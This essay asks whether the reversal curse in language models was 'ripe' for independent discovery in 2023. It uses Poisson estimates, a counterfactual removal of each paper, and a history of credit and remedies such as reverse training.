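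Researchers counting independent discoveries would first collect every paper that reports a new failure mode. Before looking for duplicates, they would define each failure by its trigger and the model's output, in a narrow and a broad version, so that they could not later adjust the definition to fit a match. They would then search preprints, forums and workshop papers from, say, three months on either side of each failure's first public date. Readers who did not know the dates would decide which reports matched. For each match, someone would have to check acknowledgements, code histories and drafts for signs that one group had learned of the failure from the other.

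This would be laborious, but 200 failures would be enough to tell whether the rate of independent discovery for language model failures is closer to the rate for protein structures or for flaws in Android. The estimate would usually be within about 3 percentage points of the true rate if that rate were 5%, and within about 6 if it were 20%.

Some duplicates would escape any search, but two teams searching separately could estimate how many. If the first team finds a duplicated failures, the second finds b, and m are on both lists, the total is roughly

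N ≈ a · b / m

With 12 duplicated failures on one team's list, 10 on the other's and 8 on both, the estimated total is 15, one more than the 14 the teams found between them. This is probably still too low, because both teams tend to find the easy duplicates and are likely to miss one reported in an obscure forum post.

A search of public documents would miss drafts that groups abandoned after reading someone else's preprint. To find those, the researchers would have to run a survey like Hagstrom's, asking a random sample of people who study language models whether anyone has anticipated their current project. The researchers should also ask for a dated file.

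## The argument from multiples to ripeness

Nobody has made such a count, so people who want to know whether a particular failure was ripe have to argue from the reports they happen to have. Applied to the reversal curse, the argument has five steps:

1. The reports of August to October 2023 concern one failure.
2. The groups that made them worked independently.
3. They reported the failure within a short time of each other.
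4. This would have been unlikely unless the failure was ripe, so it was ripe.
5. Other groups would soon have found a ripe failure without its first finder, so being first gained little time.

Anyone who accepts all five will think that looking for failures like this one is mostly a race to report them shortly before someone else would.

### One failure, found independently and at nearly the same time

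The four groups measured different things, so whether they found the same failure depends on how it is defined, and the argument must use one definition throughout. A broad definition, failing to predict A from B after training on text in which A comes first, covers all four groups. But it also covers the older work on editing facts, so the discoveries no longer count as a near-tie. The near-tie remains if the failure is defined narrowly as being unable to answer reversed questions, but then only two groups clearly found it. Counting four finders under the broad definition therefore doesn't show that the narrow failure was ripe for discovery.

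A common cause would be a better reason to treat the reports as one. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) used controlled data to separate two possible causes of the reversal curse, the order of words in training and a failure to understand that one relation is the inverse of another. It attributes the curse mainly to word order. Models that had seen facts in both orders answered forward and reversed questions with nearly identical accuracy.

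Word order may not explain every reversal failure. Diffusion language models learn to fill in blanked-out words anywhere in a text, yet *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that recent analyses still find reversal failures in models that can use the text on both sides of a word. Proposed explanations include the fragmentation of names and imbalances in the training data. But all four groups in 2023 studied autoregressive models, where word order seems to be enough to produce the failure.

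Only two of the four groups, Berglund's and Allen-Zhu and Li, have a strong claim to independence, because the other two were in contact with Berglund's.

The conference deadline may partly explain why their papers appeared only four days apart. Independent findings are also almost bound to be close together when news travels fast, so once we accept that the two groups worked independently, we learn little more from the short interval.

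However, fast news makes it more surprising that a second group got there at all. It can find the failure independently only until it hears of the first group's result. Berglund's group had probably been working on reversed questions for about twelve weeks before its preprint. If other groups find a failure at an average rate of λ per year, the chance that at least one does so within twelve weeks is

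P = 1 − e^(−12λ/52)

The chance of a second independent finder is about 21% at a rate of one finder a year and 50% at three a year. A second finder is therefore 2.4 times as likely at the higher rate, so the appearance of one is weak evidence of ripeness.

### How much the number of finders shows

The argument depends most on the claim that several groups are unlikely to find a failure independently unless it is ripe. One test of this claim compares failures whose expected number of finders over some period, μ, is 1 with failures whose μ is 3. By the Poisson formula, the chance that two or more groups find a given failure in that period is 26% for μ = 1 and 80% for μ = 3, so only failures with μ = 3 are ripe.

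Failures that nobody found leave no reports, so the comparison should cover only those that somebody did find. The chance that such a failure has at least two finders is

P(k ≥ 2 | k ≥ 1) = [1 − e^(−μ)(1 + μ)] / [1 − e^(−μ)]

and similar formulas give the chance of three or four.

| Number of finders | Compared with | μ = 1 | μ = 3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more | All failures that somebody found | 0.42 | 0.84 | 2.0 |
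| Three or more | All failures that somebody found | 0.13 | 0.61 | 4.8 |
| Four or more | All failures that somebody found | 0.030 | 0.371 | 12.4 |
| Two or more | Failures with at least two finders | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Four or more | Failures with at least two finders | 0.072 | 0.440 | 6.1 |

At μ = 1, 42% of the failures that anyone finds have two or more finders. Multiple finders are therefore common even without ripeness, and observing two or more favours μ = 3 over μ = 1 by a factor of only 2.0. Observing four or more would be much better evidence, with a factor of 12.4.

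How much this should change someone's mind depends on how common ripe failures are. Suppose one in five of the failures people find is ripe, with μ = 3, and the rest have μ = 1. Learning that a failure had at least two finders raises the probability that it was ripe from 20% to 34%. Learning that it had at least four raises it to 76%. If two of the four turn out to have heard the result from the others, the probability falls back to 34%. The reversal curse may be such a case, because only two of the groups credited with finding it have both a clear finding and a good claim to independence.

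Even the factor of 2.0 depends on the possibility of other, unrecorded finders. If a thorough search showed that exactly two groups had found a failure, the evidence would slightly favour μ = 1, because a failure with μ = 3 usually has more than two finders. The probability of exactly two is 29% for μ = 1 and 24% for μ = 3.

The way people choose their examples weakens the evidence further. The reversal curse comes up in discussions of multiples because more than one group reported it. Among failures with at least two finders, having at least two is certain whatever μ is, so it is no evidence for or against ripeness. Having at least four would still favour μ = 3, but by a factor of 6.1 instead of 12.4. Even 6.1 is too high if somebody picked the failure from a long list because it had the most finders. In a list of 100 found failures that all have μ = 1, and so are not ripe, there is about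 a 95% chance that at least one has four or more finders.

One could reply that an ordinary failure has a μ far below 1. About 2.5% of the discoveries in Hill and Stein's sample of protein structures were multiples, which corresponds to a μ of about 0.05. Having two finders favours μ = 3 over μ = 0.05 by a factor of about 34. If nobody chose the case for its two finders, this shows only that the reversal curse was easier to find, or attracted more attempts, than a typical protein structure. A μ of 1 would also explain two finders fairly well. The formula also treats the groups' attempts as independent, but a shared stimulus makes two findings more likely to occur together even when μ is low.

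### What could have made the reversal curse ripe

Since the number of finders is weak evidence, a good case for ripeness has to identify something that changed before the autumn of 2023. Fine-tuning services and open models are the obvious candidates, but they don't explain the timing by themselves. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 through OpenAI's online service, using credits from a programme for outside researchers, so they could test a model with 175 billion parameters without having to train one. They ran further tests on Llama-1, which Meta had released to researchers in February 2023. But OpenAI had offered fine-tuning of GPT-3 since 2021, and GPT-J became available in the same year, so somebody could have used these tools to run the test two years earlier.

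Neither a fine-tuning service nor an open model was necessary for the finding, since Allen-Zhu and Li used a small model based on GPT-2, which dates from 2019. Access to large models did make the finding more convincing, because Berglund's group could show that accuracy on reversed questions stayed near zero as models grew.

A better explanation is the growing interest in what models do with their training data, which all four groups were studying in 2023 for different reasons. In the comments on the forum post by Berglund and colleagues, Evans explained that his group wanted to know which inferences models can draw from training documents, partly because such inferences might make a model aware of its own situation. Allen-Zhu and Li asked whether models could manipulate the facts they had memorized or only repeat them. Their different route to the question suggests that the interest was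 probably wider than one circle of acquaintances. Models had also become good enough for the failure to stand out. In 2019, they made so many mistakes that it would hardly have surprised anyone.

Even with a good model, the failure is easy to miss. Golovneva and colleagues point out that internet text probably states most common facts in both orders. Researchers would be unlikely to test invented or obscure facts unless they were already wondering how the order in which a fact is stated affects what a model learns.

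This helps interpret Evans's remark that the curse is "a basic result once you start exploring this space". In the formula μ = n · p, he was saying that p is high for a group that explores the right questions, but not how many such groups, n, there were. If four groups each had a 70% chance of finding the failure, at least two would find it 92% of the time. If only one group were exploring, no other group could find it, however basic the result. Evans was also talking about three projects that had all succeeded, and nobody knows how many others explored the same space and missed it. But if he is right, the people who saved the field the most time may be those who first asked what models can infer from their training data, rather than those who first reversed a question.

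Some readers of the forum post had already noticed the effect independently. One had asked ChatGPT what work earned the physicist Ed Witten a Fields Medal, a mathematics prize, in 1990. It replied that he had never won one, but included him when asked who won the medal in 1990. Another reader had wondered about the effect since reading the paper on fact editing, and a third claimed to have noticed it "a while ago". These recollections are undated and may be influenced by hindsight, but they suggest that the failure was easier to notice than the lack of earlier reports implies. However, none of the three mentioned any plan to publish, so the failure may have been ripe for discovery well before anyone was likely to report it.

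### Taking away one paper at a time

The last step of the argument is that other groups would soon have found a ripe failure without its first finder. How soon depends on the period in the definition. If μ is 3 over a year, the average wait for the next finder is four months, and there is a 5% chance that nobody else finds the failure within the year. If μ is 1.7, just enough for a failure to be ripe, the average wait is seven months and the chance of no other finder is 18%. So even a ripe failure could have stayed unknown for several more months.

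For the reversal curse, we don't have to rely on such averages, because we know who the next finder was. If one of the papers had never appeared and the others had come out on the same dates, we could calculate the delay in discovery directly from the date of the earliest remaining report, whether or not the failure was ripe.

| Paper removed | Earliest clear report that models fail on reversed questions | What would be missing |
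|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | 21 September | Evidence about the pretraining of large models |
| Berglund and colleagues | 25 September | The name, the celebrity questions and the comparison with random names |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | 21 September | Training from scratch on text the researchers controlled |
| Krasheninnikov and colleagues | 21 September | Evidence from definitions |
| Both September papers | 23 October at the latest, if the Cambridge group would have had its result anyway | Any experiment designed mainly to test reversal |

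Without the paper by Berglund's group, the first clear report of the failure would have come four days later. The Cambridge group would still have had a paper to compare its own result with, but it could not have called the effect the reversal curse. No other single change would have delayed the first clear report.

Without Allen-Zhu and Li's paper, the finding would have been reported just as early but would have been less secure. A reader of the forum post argued that the main experiment exposed a weakness of fine-tuning rather than of the models themselves, and predicted that order would matter less, or not at all, if the facts were part of pretraining. Evans thought pretraining would give similar results and could cite the influence estimates from Grosse's group as evidence, but his own group had not tested it because of the cost. Allen-Zhu and Li had trained models from scratch, and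 those models failed too. Their result removed the simplest version of the objection within days of the first report. It did not settle the matter completely, because the reader's prediction was mainly about very strong models and Allen-Zhu and Li's models were small.

The delay is much harder to estimate if both September papers are removed. The Cambridge result might have drawn attention to the failure in October, but it was one check among several in a paper about something else. Grosse's paper had been public since August, and an obvious next step was to train a model on facts in one order and test it in the other. Somebody might have done this within weeks, or people might just as easily have regarded the matter as a detail of how influence estimates work. Here the argument does need ripeness, because it can no longer rely on a known finder.

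The exercise also assumes that the remaining papers would have stayed the same. Without Grosse's paper, Berglund's group might have designed or presented its main experiment differently. Allen-Zhu and Li's paper is the safest substitute, because they had finished their first version before Berglund's group posted its paper.

### Name, credit and reception

Allen-Zhu and Li's paper would have reported the failure four days later, but it might not have had the same effect on other researchers. Berglund and colleagues opened with an example that anyone could try, and that would seem odd even to a reader who knew nothing about machine learning. GPT-4 correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not answer when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was.

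The example of Cruise's mother was rather poor evidence. Berglund and colleagues admitted in their forum post that GPT-4 could sometimes answer correctly with a different prompt. A reader objected that people refer to Cruise's mother by several names, and a co-author agreed that the example was badly chosen. It still worked very well as a demonstration. Allen-Zhu and Li also gave examples from GPT-4, but these involved finding the sentence before a given one in a Jane Austen novel and filling in the missing parts of Chinese idioms and poems. Most of their abstract was about the wider claim that models manipulate knowledge badly.

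The forum post received 74 comments, and the economics blog Marginal Revolution linked to the work. The post's readers disagreed about whether the result was surprising. One thought it "pretty obvious" from the title, while another would confidently have predicted the opposite for the largest models. Evans wrote that many of the AI researchers he had asked before publication were surprised. The pseudonymous writer gwern thought the research "a bit too half-baked" for so much discussion, because nobody had yet checked whether training on reversed text would remove the problem. If gwern was right, the paper's presentation drew more attention than its evidence alone would have.

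Other researchers took up the name almost at once. *Untying the Reversal Curse via Bidirectional Language Model Editing* (October 2023) tested methods for changing individual facts, including the method that had given an early hint of the problem, on four models of different sizes. The methods worked well in the direction of the edit but badly in reverse. In 2026, *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* called the curse "one of the most well-known failure modes".

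The best evidence that the name mattered is that Allen-Zhu used it in the paper he wrote with Golovneva and colleagues, although he had good reason to prefer his own term, "inverse search". The paper describes the discovery in two ways. Its review of earlier research says that both groups identified the curse in concurrent work and that the name came from Berglund's. Elsewhere it refers to the time "when the reversal curse was discovered in Allen-Zhu & Li". Both statements can be true of a multiple, but each on its own might give a reader a different idea of who found what.

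Later papers credit the two groups less evenly. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* cites Berglund and colleagues for the curse and never cites Allen-Zhu and Li's paper. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* and *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* also cite Berglund's group when they introduce the curse. These papers are a biased sample, because a search for "reversal curse" mostly finds work by people who have read the paper that coined the term. Researchers who study how models store and use facts may well cite Allen-Zhu and Li for their results on the other three tasks. A fair comparison would start from papers on factual knowledge in general and count how many cite each group for the failure to reverse facts.

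Even a fair count would not show how Allen-Zhu and Li's paper would have fared on its own. It came out while people were already discussing the same result under a catchier name. Otherwise, some of that attention might have gone to inverse search, and a forum reader could have turned the result into a simple question about a celebrity's mother within a week. Judging by the actual reception therefore probably overstates how much the field would have lost without Berglund's paper.

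### Delay in observing, accepting and fixing the failure

The counterfactual delay depends on whether one dates the first public observation of the failure, its acceptance by other researchers, or the discovery of a remedy. Without the paper by Berglund's group, the first public observation would have come four days later, give or take a day or two. The delays to acceptance and a remedy could be longer.

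Acceptance has no exact date, but one sign of it is that researchers outside the original groups start building on a result. For the reversal curse, this happened by October 2023, when the paper on model editing appeared. Without Berglund's paper, one unfavourable possibility is that few people would have paid attention to inverse search until Allen-Zhu and his colleagues returned to it in March 2024, delaying acceptance by about five months. The delay could have been only weeks if somebody had quickly given the failure a good name and a simple example. There is not enough evidence to choose between these estimates, but both are much longer than four days.

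The remedy could have come from several sources. In the forum discussion, gwern asked why one could not simply reverse the text during pretraining. Golovneva and colleagues later developed this idea as "reverse training". One version cuts each text into random chunks of up to 25 tokens and reverses the order of the chunks, but not the words within them, so most names stay intact. The model trains on both the original and the reversed text. When Golovneva and colleagues used reverse training to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on invented facts that put the name first, its accuracy in producing the name from the description rose from 0% to 99%.

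More than one group also found the remedy. Golovneva and colleagues describe a paper by Guo and colleagues as concurrent work and the closest to their own. Guo and colleagues' paper also reversed and shuffled chunks of text, but it used another language model to choose the chunks and applied the method only to fine-tuning. Earlier, in November 2023, another group proposed a change to the model's design and training procedure.

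Allen-Zhu and Li refer to reverse training as a follow-up to their own research, so it could have appeared at about the same time without Berglund's paper. They also suggested a different kind of remedy. GPT-4 could find the Bible verse before a given one by writing down the verse's number, subtracting one and recalling the verse with that number, because verse numbers appear both before and after the verses in much text. Adding line numbers to other important documents might help in the same way. On this evidence, Allen-Zhu and Li's paper may have done more for the remedies than Berglund's, even though it came second.

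None of these remedies solved the problem for ordinary pretraining. When Golovneva and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on general text, reverse training raised its success at naming a celebrity from a parent from 3.9% to only 10.4%, even with ten attempts per question. A comparison model trained with the same amount of computation did slightly better on standard tests, averaging 49.4 against 47.6. Companies would have to accept slightly lower test scores for a modest gain on questions that few of their users ask.

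Work on remedies continued in 2026. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* adds sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data. These sentences contain no information about whom Alice is married to, but a 1-billion-parameter model trained on them answered about half of the reversed questions correctly, compared with almost none without them. The paper explains this with a proof for a very simple model. Training on such sentences changes which of the many possible solutions the model reaches, and the new solution also stores the reversed facts.

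Researchers have spent three years looking for a remedy, and starting four days later would hardly have made a difference. It might have mattered more if the groups that joined the search in the first few months had not taken an interest, especially if no one else would have done their work. A researcher who wants a failure fixed sooner may therefore gain more by making the report easy to understand and test than by posting it a few days earlier.
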